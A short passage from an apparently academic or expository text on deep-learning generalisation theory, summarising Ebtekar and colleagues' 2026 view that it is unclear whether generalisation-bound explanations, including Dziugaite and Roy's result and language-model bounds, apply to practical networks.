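Ebtekar and colleagues conclude in 2026 that it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether explanations of this kind apply to practical networks, though they cite Dziugaite and Roy's result and the language-model bounds as positive signs. They add that, as with the lines and cubics in the introduction, a small generalisation gap would not explain why practical networks can fit new problems in the first place.
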